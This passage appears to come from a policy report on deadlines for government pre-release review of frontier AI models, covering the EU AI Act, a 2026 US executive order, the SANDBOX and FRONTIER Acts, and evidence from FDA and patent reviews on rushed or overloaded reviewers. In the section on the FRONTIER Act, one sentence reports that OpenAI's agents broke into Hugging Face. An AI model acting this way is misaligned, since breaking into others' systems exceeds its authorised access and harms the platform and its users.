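The Act deals with general-purpose models, including frontier models, in a separate chapter. Their developers have duties under it but do not have to apply for approval before release, so there is no application that could be deemed approved. Article 60 does not cover testing inside a developer's own laboratory either. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 2(8) still exempts pre-release research and testing from the Act, except for tests in real-world conditions.

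A frontier model could come under Article 60 indirectly. If a company built a recruitment tool on one and wanted to try it on real applicants, it would have to submit a testing plan, and the test could be approved by default if the regulator didn't respond within 30 days. The approval would cover only that company's test, and the model's developer could release the model without it.

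## AI review in the United States in 2026: a 30-day window with no stated consequence

In June 2026 President Trump invited AI companies to let the government examine their most powerful new models for up to 30 days before sharing them. His order did not specify what should happen if officials needed longer. In two cases that became public that month, the companies waited, with no deadline, until officials were satisfied. Two bills in Congress set clearer consequences for when officials fail to act. Under one, an agency that did not reply could lose its say over whether an AI product is exempted from its rules. The other would end an emergency ban on a model if the government did not renew it in time.

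### What the order provides

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time. In a *pre-release review*, the government examines such a model before its developer makes it available to others. No federal law requires a developer to submit to this review.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, created a voluntary review of new AI models. Under the text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) first uses a classified test to determine whether a model's hacking abilities are strong enough to make it a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model can then give the government access "for a period of up to 30 days" before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which are organisations that get a model early, such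 as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory licence or preclearance for new models.

The order lacks most of the parts of a shot clock. The developer does not file an application, officials do not have to reach a decision, and there is no completeness check, tolling or extension. The window is "up to" 30 days, so a developer could offer only ten. The NSA also has no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, and a slow decision could delay every later step, much as a slow environmental finding does in California.

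Suppose a developer plans to release a new model to its partners on 1 October and gives the government access on 1 September. At the end of the month, the reviewers are still testing whether the model can break into a power company's network. The order does not extend their time or tell the developer to wait, and no law requires permission, so the developer may go ahead. The formal default is release, but this is not deemed approval, because there is no permit to receive. Officials could still act against the model the next day if they had some other legal power. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not use it to force the reviewers to finish, as Barr Laboratories tried to do with the FDA.

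*What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a law firm's guide by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, reports that an earlier proposal would have given the government 90 days. Cutting this to 30 shortened the possible delay for developers and for customers, who may be waiting for a new model that fixes a security flaw in the old one. But it also made the government less likely to finish its review in time. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review may be too short to identify the risks, and that some developers may not take part.

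Hayes and colleagues point out that the order contains no penalty for a developer that refuses and no power to block a release. They also expect the public to wait longer than 30 days, because developers usually give a model to partners before everyone else.

### Two models that had to wait

Trump signed the order after Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in April that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable. Export controls normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, but these forced Anthropic to withdraw both models from public use. The models returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

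OpenAI had meanwhile planned to release its new model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on 26 June. Instead it gave the model to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. The company and its head, Sam Altman, said the government had asked for this. On 8 July, 12 days after the planned release, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes both cases and argues that the review is "voluntary" in name only.

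Both delays were shorter than 30 days, but neither fell within the order's window. Anthropic's models were already on the market. GPT-5.6 had already reached trusted partners, which is when the window closes. OpenAI then had to wait to release it to the public, and the order sets no limit on that period. The administration also had not finished its detailed framework for the reviews. The cases therefore show that officials can obtain a delay without using the window, but not what happens when the 30 days run out before a review is finished.

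The Center for American Progress's argument depends partly on why OpenAI agreed to a short delay. The think tank is sure that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. The timing is consistent with this, but OpenAI described the request as part of its continuing work with the government, and it could have agreed for other reasons. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects more to the secrecy and to a president deciding alone which companies may release their products.

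Whatever its motives, OpenAI waited until officials agreed, so the arrangement worked like a licence with no deadline for a decision. With a shot clock, OpenAI would have known how long the delay could last. Under the published rules, its only alternative to waiting was to ignore the request and see what the government did.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and the White House says they finished on 1 August. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) says the framework covers certain models whose code is not public. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) found that the large companies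 had read the rules, while the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the administration to publish the rules.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes what it sees as abuses of presidential power, sued under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the reviews. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the White House later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the things outsiders did not know.

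The framework may therefore set a firm deadline and a default outcome if reviewers miss it, but only the companies that have read the framework would know. Even a well-designed deadline loses much of its value if it is secret, because developers that have not seen the framework cannot plan around it. The public also cannot tell whether a new model went on sale because reviewers had finished or because they had run out of time.

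### The reviewers and their workload

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, has a budget of about $15 million. The EPA spent about six times as much in 2025 on its main chemical risk programme, which still misses most of its deadlines. The comparison is loose because the EPA receives far more applications, but CAISI clearly has little capacity to run several large reviews at once.

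CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier agreements gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The order gives the leading roles to other bodies, chiefly the NSA, the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and requires them only to consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director. The government can therefore draw on more reviewers than CAISI has. But the order provides no new funding and does not specify who will do the technical work or how many people each agency will assign.

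Companies released models quickly that autumn. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model, on 9 November, according to its announcement. OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra in the middle of the month. On 18 November Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis counted as the company's fourth model in seven weeks. If each company had given the government a full 30 days to review its model before release, all three reviews would have overlapped for about three weeks, from 19 October to 9 November. Reviews of Google's earlier models would have added to the government's workload.

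CAISI also isn't established by law, which makes it easier for an administration to shrink or reorganize it. On 25 June the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the centre in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorization does not provide the money, so the number of reviewers CAISI could afford would still depend on how much Congress appropriates each year.

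### The SANDBOX Act: 90 days to object

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, S. 2750, would let companies test AI products without following some federal rules. A company could ask the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy for a two-year waiver of an agency's regulations or guidance, and could renew it up to four times, for ten years in all. For example, a company that sells AI software for reading X-rays could seek relief from an FDA rule. The bill would not create a review of frontier models.

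Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), the office's director has 14 days to pass a completed application to each agency whose rules the applicant wants waived. Each agency then has 90 days to approve or deny the waiver and explain its decision, and may request one 30-day extension. If an agency sends no decision, the director "shall presume" that it does not object and may proceed with the application.

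If an application were complete on 1 March, the agency would receive its copy by 15 March and have to answer by 13 June, or by 13 July with an extension. If the director granted the waiver on 13 July, the company would receive a written agreement by 27 August.

This is close to deemed approval, but the agency's silence only removes an objection, and the director still has to act. A waiver also has no effect until the company signs an agreement with both the director and the head of the agency. The bill doesn't specify what happens if an agency that didn't respond to the application also doesn't respond to the agreement. The company could challenge the director in court for failing to provide an agreement, but it has no similar right under the bill against an agency head who will not sign.

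An agency's silence would also affect the agreement, which must set terms to reduce any risk that the agency described in its decision. Without a decision, the agreement would have no list of risks to address. The director could presumably add terms, and the company must in any case report harm to consumers within 72 hours. But the agreement would lack input from the people who know the most about the rule, such as the FDA's device reviewers.

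A timely refusal would protect an agency less than it protects a city or a state. The agency must explain how the waiver could cause harm, how likely the harm is and why it could not approve part of the request. The company can then appeal to the director, who may overrule the agency within 60 days. The director may also file applications, and the same presumption applies to them. The director could therefore propose waiving an agency's rule and, if the agency did not answer within 90 days, move towards granting the waiver. Companies could then apply to use it.

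A supporter could reply that agencies otherwise have little reason to answer, since a company waiting for a waiver has no product on the market and few customers to complain. The bill also makes waivers temporary and lets the director revoke one if the company breaks the agreement. These limits offer real protection, but more against a faulty shopping assistant than against a product whose first mistake could injure a patient.

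Cruz introduced the bill on 10 September 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee. It had not become law by February 2026, and there is no sign of a vote since.

### The FRONTIER Act: verifiers and emergency orders

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. Its five original cosponsors included Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

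The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a developer release a frontier model at any time without prior approval, provided that it had published a report on the model's risks by then. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an *independent verification organization*, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would continuously assess whether the company adequately controlled catastrophic risks, and report at least every six months. The assessment would also cover models that the company used only internally.

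A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model by emergency order, before or after its release. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

As in California's scheme for private plan checkers, the company would choose and pay the verifier. To limit the resulting pressure to be lenient, the FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to prove their independence from the AI industry. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had passed turned out to be unsafe, but it would be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe.

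#### What happens if the Commerce Department is late

The bill gives the department several deadlines, and the consequences of missing them differ.

| Task | Time limit | If the department is late |
|---|---|---|
| Write rules for companies' safety plans | 180 days after the bill becomes law | No stated consequence, and companies must still publish plans after a year |
| Write rules for licensing verifiers | 180 days after the bill becomes law | No stated consequence, but licensing cannot properly begin |
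| Decide a verifier's licence application | None | The largest developers' duty to hire a verifier may not begin |
| Decide a developer's challenge to a provisional emergency order | 30 days | The department cannot issue a final order, so the restriction ends |
| Replace a provisional order with a final one | At most 45 days | The restriction ends |
| Renew a final order | 90 days | The restriction ends |
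| Answer a developer's request to lift an order | 14 days | No stated consequence |

Delays in licensing verifiers would favour developers, because the largest companies would not have to hire one until at least a year after the department had licensed the first with capacity to take on work. If the department used its full 180 days to write the rules, the duty could start no earlier than about 18 months after the bill became law. If licensing took three years, the duty would start after four. Companies could release models in the meantime, although they would still have to publish safety plans and hire an outside auditor each year to check their compliance. The bill lets the department charge fees for keeping its register of developers but not for licensing verifiers, so a shortage of staff could easily slow licensing.

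The emergency orders have a true shot clock, but it applies to a prohibition, not a permit. If the Secretary serves a provisional order on a developer on 1 March, the order ends by 15 April. If the developer asks for a hearing on 11 March, the Secretary must decide by 10 April, which leaves five days to issue a final order. A decision on 20 April would be too late, because the law allows a final order only while the provisional one is in force.

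The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order against the same activity without materially different facts. The bill also makes these orders the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A missed deadline could therefore leave a model that officials believed to be dangerous free to operate until they learned new facts. The bill makes no exception for a government shutdown, although the one in 2025 lasted about six weeks, nearly as long as a provisional order lasts.

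Without the time limits, an official could suspend a company's main product on a preliminary finding and never reach a final one. Courts could review a final order if the developer sued, but they could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The 45-day limit prevents the Secretary from avoiding that fuller review by leaving an order provisional indefinitely.

But 45 days is long enough to repeat much of what happened in June. Anthropic's models were off the market for 19 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order could have kept them off for just as long without court review if the Secretary had judged that they posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have had to give Anthropic a chance to fix the problem before issuing the order, unless the danger was too urgent, and to notify Congress within three days. The bill might not stop the department from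 using export controls again, because it bars other restrictions only if they rest substantially on imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could give a different reason, such as keeping a model away from a foreign government.

#### Little time left in this Congress

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce and science committees. It was still pending in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, had pushed for a committee vote that month. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that he also wanted rules on containing models, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills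 Cleared Committee this Summer*.

Neither bill appears to have passed either chamber by early December. Both will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control.

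## Do deadlines with automatic approval reward overloading the reviewer?

Automatic approval can reward companies for sending a regulator more applications than it can review. This depends mainly on whether officials respond to an unread application on the last day by letting the deadline pass, which helps the applicant, or by refusing it, which hurts the applicant. Studies of drug and patent reviews suggest that officials who are short of time approve more readily, and perhaps less carefully. The studies do not identify any company that caused the shortage on purpose.

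The argument against automatic approval is that it rewards applicants for overloading the agency. An agency's capacity is fixed in the short run because new reviewers take time to hire and train, but applicants decide how many applications to file, when to file them and how complicated to make them. Each application beyond the agency's capacity lets one more through without a full review, so companies with weak applications gain from adding to the agency's workload. Under ordinary licensing, extra filings would only lengthen everyone's wait, as in the EPA's backlog of new chemicals.

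Agencies have some room to work harder. Atherley found in *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* that from 1995 to 2014 they met only about half of the rulemaking deadlines set by Congress, but nearly 80% of those set by judges. Judges may have chosen more realistic dates, but their orders are also harder to ignore. The threat of automatic approval could similarly make an agency move staff from other duties, though this would help only to a limited extent.

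### Eight models and time for five

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Eight AI models arrive at the start of a month, and the reviewer can finish five before the deadline. One model in 20 has a fault that should disqualify it, and a full review catches 80% of these faults.

The eight models contain 0.4 faulty ones on average. If the reviewer had time for all eight, a fifth of the faulty ones would slip through, or 0.08 a month. With time for only five, the reviewer would miss 0.05 faulty models among those five, and the three unchecked models would add another 0.15. The total would be 0.20 a month, so the public would get a faulty model about every five months instead of about once a year.

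More generally, suppose that N models arrive, the reviewer finishes K of them, a share p of the models is faulty, and a review catches a share c of the faults. If N is at least K, the expected number of faulty releases is p × (N − cK). An extra model adds 0.01 faulty releases on average if the reviewer has time for it, and 0.05 if not.

A company can also use up a reviewer's time with one complicated application. If a normal review takes six days and one file takes 12, a reviewer who takes on that file will finish four reviews in a 30-day month instead of five. The expected number of faulty releases then rises to 0.24.

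### What a company gains by filing more

Suppose instead that five companies file one model each, and one of them knows that its model is faulty. The reviewer has time for all five, but a review has a 20% chance of missing the fault and releasing the model. The company then files three harmless variants as well. The reviewer still has time for only five files, and the other three are approved automatically at the deadline. If the reviewer picks the five at random, the faulty model's chance of release rises to 50%. With 15 variants, it would be 80%.

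Most companies would gain much less, because they do not know whether their model is faulty. A company with the ordinary 1-in-20 risk of a faulty model has a 4% chance of refusal when the reviewer has time for everybody. Three extra filings would reduce that to 2.5%, a small return for the work of preparing them. A company with a sound model gains nothing if reviewers never refuse sound models. The other four companies would also benefit without paying for the extra filings. Flooding is therefore most attractive to a company that knows of a problem with its product and has a lot of money at stake.

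Reviewing the riskiest models first removes much of the gain from overloading the reviewer. Suppose a quick look at every file gives a faulty model a seven-in-eight chance of being among the five that get a full review. Its chance of release then falls from 50% to 30%, and expected faulty releases fall from 0.20 to 0.12. A reviewer who sorted files this way would spend little time on variants that were obviously harmless. The company could respond by making its variants look dangerous or its faulty model look routine, so the sorting works best if it relies on information that the company does not control.

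### Refusing what nobody has read

A reviewer who is running out of time can issue a protective denial instead of letting the deadline bring automatic approval, as state water boards have done to avoid losing their power to decide. If the reviewer in the example refuses the three unread models on the last day, the overload hurts the applicants.

| What the reviewer does with the eight models | Expected faulty releases | Chance that a faulty model is released | Sound models refused, on average |
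|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews all eight | 0.08 | 20% | 0 |
| Reviews five at random and lets three through | 0.20 | 50% | 0 |
| Reviews the five riskiest and lets three through | 0.12 | 30% | 0 |
| Reviews five at random and refuses three | 0.05 | 12.5% | 2.85 |

The company with the faulty model would now lower its own chance of release from 20% to 12.5% by filing variants. The variants would hurt companies with sound models more, because each would go from certain approval with five filings to a 37.5% chance of refusal with eight.

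On these numbers, refusing an unread model blocks a sound one 19 times out of 20, so refusal makes sense only if releasing a faulty model does more than 19 times as much harm as refusing a sound one. That ratio is plausible for a drug like thalidomide but unlikely for an antenna on a lamp post. Refusal is easier to justify if the company can apply again next month, because it then loses only a month or so.

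Officials also need legal grounds to refuse an application. Where the agency has to prove a fault, a reviewer who has not read the file has no grounds to cite. A right of appeal makes this problem worse, because the official may later have to defend reasons that were only guesses.

The risk of blame also affects whether a rushed reviewer approves or refuses. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) observe in a footnote to *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, their study of FDA deadlines, that rejecting a drug before the deadline often just returns the work to the company, at much less risk to the FDA's reputation than an approval. But Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) suggest in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* why rushed drug regulators might still lean towards approval. The public can immediately see how many drugs an agency has approved, while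 side effects may take years to appear, and companies and patients usually press for approval. A reviewer will probably find it easiest to refuse when the refusal is temporary, the law accepts missing evidence as a reason and few people are waiting for the product.

Even then, refusals do not give the reviewer more time. If the three refused models return next month along with eight new ones, the reviewer will have 11 files to review but only enough time for five.

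### Drugs approved just before the deadline

The best-known evidence on rushed reviews comes from the FDA's targets for new drugs. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of reviews, and the FDA has promised to finish most reviews within a set time. The target was six months for priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments, and 12 months for standard ones, cut to ten after 1997. The FDA was supposed to meet nine targets out of ten and risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it failed. A missed target did not trigger automatic approval, so this evidence is about time pressure, not automatic approval.

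*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) reported that approvals bunched just before the targets and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the findings. Carpenter revisited the subject in the 2012 study, with different co-authors and more years of data.

Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, estimating how likely the FDA was to approve a drug in each month of its review if it had not already done so. Under the six-month target, a priority drug was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the likelihood had dropped nearly twelvefold. Earlier drugs showed no such peak. For standard drugs, the peak came in month 12 under the first target and month 10 under the second, though the second peak was less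 distinct. Since the peak moved with the target, the target very probably caused it.

The safety findings are less certain. The team studied 337 drugs approved from 1993 onwards, comparing those approved in the two months before a target with the rest. They adjusted for the disease, the year, the company's experience, the drug's priority status and the number of existing treatments. Drugs approved just before the target had 3.27 times the odds of a serious new warning on the label and 6.92 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons. Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so the second figure is very imprecise, with a margin of error from about 1.5 to 32.

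Carpenter and colleagues suspected that reviewers were rushing the last stage, when they settle the wording of the label and consult outside experts. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff had complained of too little time for these tasks. The researchers also found that outside committees were less likely to review a drug before approval once the targets existed. They did not directly test whether the missing discussions caused the safety problems, or measure how many patients benefited from getting good drugs sooner.

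#### The FDA's reply and a separate study

In *Time Enough for Safety*, the FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli rejected the safety findings, arguing that the 2012 study contained clear data errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting the data and adding more factors, they found that the link between time pressure and later safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". They worked for the agency under criticism, but that does not make them wrong about the data. There were so few withdrawals that correcting a handful of cases could change the result considerably.

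A separate team later found a smaller effect. According to the abstract in katheride's *Hot Topics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues followed 222 drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, 71 of them had had at least one new safety problem, such as a warning or a withdrawal. Those approved close to a deadline had these problems at 1.9 times the rate of the others, with a margin of error of about 1.2 to 3.1.

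In the same study, treatments that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety problems as the rest. If speed alone caused the harm, the drugs reviewed fastest should have had the most problems. A likely explanation is that reviewers approve straightforward drugs quickly and need all the available time for difficult ones. Difficult drugs may have more safety problems later even if nobody rushed the decision. The researchers adjusted for several features of the drugs, but probably could not account for everything that made a reviewer hesitate.

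FDA staff reached a different conclusion in the same year. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) found that drugs approved with a serious warning or after priority review were more likely to have serious problems later, but that other easily measured facts about a review generally did not predict such problems. The results may differ partly because Downing's team also counted the FDA's safety communications, which made up almost half of its events. The bunching is well established, while the extra safety risk is plausible but disputed.

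#### Busy Decembers

Regulators also seem to rush when no law requires it. Cohen and colleagues found that about 19% of drug approvals in the United States, Europe and Asia took place in December, compared with the 8% or so expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving in the United States but not in Asia, and before Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the United States. Cohen and colleagues concluded that officials like to finish pending work before a break. Drugs approved in these periods had more reported side effects, including deaths, even after adjusting for the type of disease and other factors.

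The study's most relevant evidence on overload is its comparison of busy and quiet Decembers. In years when regulators had approved relatively few drugs by the end of November, they approved an especially large number in December, and those drugs had even more reported side effects. This suggests that a heavy workload can lower the quality of a review, though pressure to improve the year's total could have the same effect. The evidence is also limited because popular drugs attract more reports when more people take them, and because the data don't show when regulators rejected a drug.

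An FDA spokesperson responded in Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects* that nearly 40% of approvals took place in December before the 1992 law, but that the share for entirely new drugs had since fallen to about 12%. If so, formal deadlines, which are spread over the year as applications arrive, may have reduced the December rush while creating a rush to meet each deadline.

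#### From review targets to automatic approval

In *The Downside of Deadlines*, Carpenter and Grimmer (2009) use a mathematical model to explain why a deadline might lead to mistakes. A reviewer gradually learns how good and how dangerous a product is. Waiting gives the reviewer more evidence but delays the product's benefits. A bonus for deciding on time makes waiting less attractive, so the reviewer approves on weaker evidence. The number of wrongful approvals grows with the bonus, often exponentially. Decision times can also become less predictable even as the average falls, which would weaken the argument that deadlines give applicants a date to plan around.

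The reviewer in this model can only approve or wait, and cannot issue a protective denial. The drug studies have a similar gap because Carpenter and colleagues included only drugs that the FDA eventually approved. If the FDA also rushed refusals before its target dates, those refusals would not appear in the data.

Automatic approval also gives reviewers a different incentive from the FDA's deadlines. An FDA reviewer can avoid missing the target by approving a drug on the last day. Under automatic approval, the product goes on sale even if the reviewer does nothing, so a reviewer gains little by rushing to approve it. A reviewer who has doubts and wants to refuse or attach conditions has more reason to rush. The FDA studies are therefore good evidence that deadlines change when officials decide, but weak evidence on whether automatic approval would push them toward approving or refusing.

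### Patent examiners with less time

Patent law is closer to the situation the overload argument describes. A US patent examiner must grant an application unless they can state a reason to reject it, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a problem has to approve it, even though applications are not approved automatically when a deadline passes.

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) used this system to measure what happens when reviewers have less time. The Patent Office expects examiners to work faster as they become more senior, so each promotion cuts their time per application by roughly 10% to 15%. For an application on artificial intelligence, a junior examiner gets 45.1 hours and a senior one 23.4. The average across the office is about 19 hours, which must cover the search for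 earlier inventions and any argument with the applicant.

The study covered 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 and decided by July 2012. It followed the same examiners through their promotions, so lenient examiners could not distort the result by staying in the job longer. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so senior examiners are unlikely to have received better inventions.

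As examiners' review time fell by about half, the share of applications they granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points. They searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer obviousness rejections, which take a lot of work because an examiner may have to combine several older documents. Owners were also less likely to renew the extra patents, and later patents cited them less often. These patterns suggest lower quality, but they don't prove that any particular patent was invalid.

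Senior examiners also work with less supervision, which could explain the additional grants. Frakes and Wasserman can separate the two effects because most of the promotions changed the time allowance but not the supervision. They assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly. If junior examiners were too strict, some of the additional grants would have been improvements. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports their estimate that doubling examination times would lower the grant rate by 19 percentage points.

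This is stronger evidence than the drug studies that lack of time leads to approval, at least when the reviewer must find grounds to refuse. The study design is better, and the rule is more like automatic approval. But a bad patent may cost competitors money, and they can challenge it in court, while a dangerous drug may injure people before anyone notices.

#### Applicants who keep coming back

A second study by Frakes and Wasserman, *Does the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Grant Too Many Bad Patents*, found that refusals can also add to an overloaded office's work. An unsuccessful patent applicant can often file again for the same invention, while a grant closes the case. The study found that the office leaned most towards granting in fields where applicants had often filed again, such as computing and health technology.

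A patent office with a large backlog also has a financial reason to grant patents. Frakes and Wasserman explain that such an office can try either to raise more revenue or to discourage filings. Granting a patent raises revenue because the owner then pays further fees, and it also avoids another filing for the same invention.

This makes it less likely that protective denials will stop applicants from benefiting by overloading the reviewer. A denial discourages an applicant only if reapplying is burdensome or unlikely to work. If applicants can reapply easily and without limit, officials may eventually grant a weak application to be rid of it.

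### Has anyone flooded a reviewer on purpose?

None of these studies documents a company filing extra applications to exhaust a reviewer. Cohen and colleagues tested for a related tactic, drug companies timing their applications to get a hurried December review. A company aiming for December would file a standard application in February or a priority one in June. In the American data, applications did not surge in either month.

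Applicants can overload a reviewer, and may gain from it, without planning to. Repeat patent filings are deliberate and add to the backlog, but applicants obviously file them to get the patent. Likewise, a wireless company that files 40 small-cell applications in a day may be building a network rather than trying to overwhelm the city.

The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that flooding does not happen. A company that flooded a regulator would have no reason to admit it, and its filings could look like ordinary business. Flooding is still likely to be rare, because applications cost money to prepare, competitors would share the benefit of an overloaded regulator, and a company that deals with the same officials every year may not want to annoy them. It would be more tempting if software made applications cheap to produce, or if one approval were worth far more than the cost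 of many filings.

Ordinary overload, on the other hand, is common, and approving an application nobody has read is equally risky whatever caused the backlog. A rule against filing in bad faith would miss most of the problem. It would also be hard to enforce, as the courts found when they tried to work out whether a state or a dam owner had wanted a delay. Limits on volume and better funding work without proof of motive.

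### Remedies for overload

#### Fees that pay for reviewers

If each application's fee covers the cost of its review, review capacity can grow with the number of applications. Fees helped the FDA expand in this way. Its drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, although some of that growth may have come before the fees began.

A fee that pays for the extra reviews can make flooding ineffective even if it is too low to deter the company. In the earlier example, three extra filings raised a faulty model's chance of release by 30 percentage points. If release were worth $10 million to the company, those filings would be worth $3 million, so a fee of less than $1 million each would not deter it. But if a fee of $200,000 paid for a full review, the agency could examine all eight models. The faulty model's chance would return to 20%, and the company would have spent $600,000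 on extra filings without improving it.

Applicants pay fees when they apply, but the agency may take a year to find a trained reviewer. An agency that can borrow qualified staff at short notice, or has saved earlier fees, can handle a sudden increase in applications much better than one that must start recruiting. A reviewing body with a small fixed budget, such as CAISI, has neither option unless Congress provides it.

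Agencies also should not earn more by approving applications. In testimony to the Senate, Wasserman proposed abolishing the fee that applicants pay when the Patent Office issues a patent. Owners would still pay to renew their patents, but the office's funding would no longer depend on that income. Penalties for lateness also need care, since the threat of losing fees may have contributed to the FDA's rush before its targets.

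#### Limits on filings

A cap on how many applications one company may have under review directly addresses flooding. If each company could submit only one model at a time, the company with the faulty model could not file three variants alongside it. The cap would need to cover subsidiaries and partners, and it should prevent a company from packing four products into one application. It would not stop eight separate companies from each filing one model in the same month.

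Frakes and Wasserman recommend limiting repeat applications for the same invention, reforming fees, and giving examiners more time. The limit would make a refusal more final, so an overloaded office would have less reason to give in. It would also make a hasty refusal more harmful, because an applicant with a good invention would have fewer chances to correct a mistake. A fair version might not count a refusal toward the limit if the office issued it only because time was running out.

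#### Clocks that lengthen with volume

A deadline can also depend on the number of applications. In the example, the reviewer finishes five models in 30 days, or one every six days. A rule could add six days for each model beyond the fifth, so eight models would have a 48-day deadline. The reviewer could then examine all eight, which would reduce expected faulty releases from 0.20 to 0.08 but add 18 days of delay. Applicants would still have a date to plan around if the agency published the formula and the number of pending applications.

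This would let a company delay a competitor by filing three variants of its own application. The law could prevent that by lengthening the clock only for the company that filed several applications. The clock for its second application might start when the agency had decided the first, and its competitors would keep their original deadlines.

Longer clocks work for a temporary surge but not for a permanent shortage of review capacity. If eight models arrived every month and the agency could still review only five, the backlog would grow by three a month. After six months, 18 models would be waiting, or about 108 days of work, and the deadline would mean little. The agency would need more staff or fewer applications.

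#### A second look after a busy period

Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading approvals more evenly over the year, or placing some drugs approved in busy periods in a "holding tank", where officials would review them again before giving final permission. Officials could hold only the drugs for which a mistake would do the most damage, so most applicants would not have to wait. The economists add that if regulators are generally too strict, it makes more sense to relax the standard for every drug than to relax it only for those that come up in December.

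Automatic approval could also be provisional, like the interim franchises for cable companies. That would reduce the reward for overloading the reviewer, because an unread application would no longer lead straight to full approval. But the agency would still need time to review those applications later, and if it were always short of time, the provisional approvals would form their own backlog.

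## Would automatic approval suit frontier AI review?

Automatic release could work for an AI model that stays on its developer's servers, if reviewers had found nothing worrying by the deadline and officials had clear legal power to restrict the model later. Current law does not clearly give officials that power, so Congress would have to grant it first. Automatic release would work badly for downloadable models, because nobody can take back the copies.

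### The case for release at the deadline

Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, accepts that a government may reasonably examine powerful models before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) objects to a review with no published limits, like the one that delayed GPT-5.6 in June, and proposes a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model. Officials who want to keep restricting it would have to cite a specific legal power and state their reasons.

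De Mooy would also allow only five outcomes for a review. Officials could let the release proceed, attach conditions, limit it to certain users, delay it for a fixed time to gather more evidence, or restrict it under a named legal power. Each outcome would need written reasons tied to published standards, and the developer could appeal to a different government authority.

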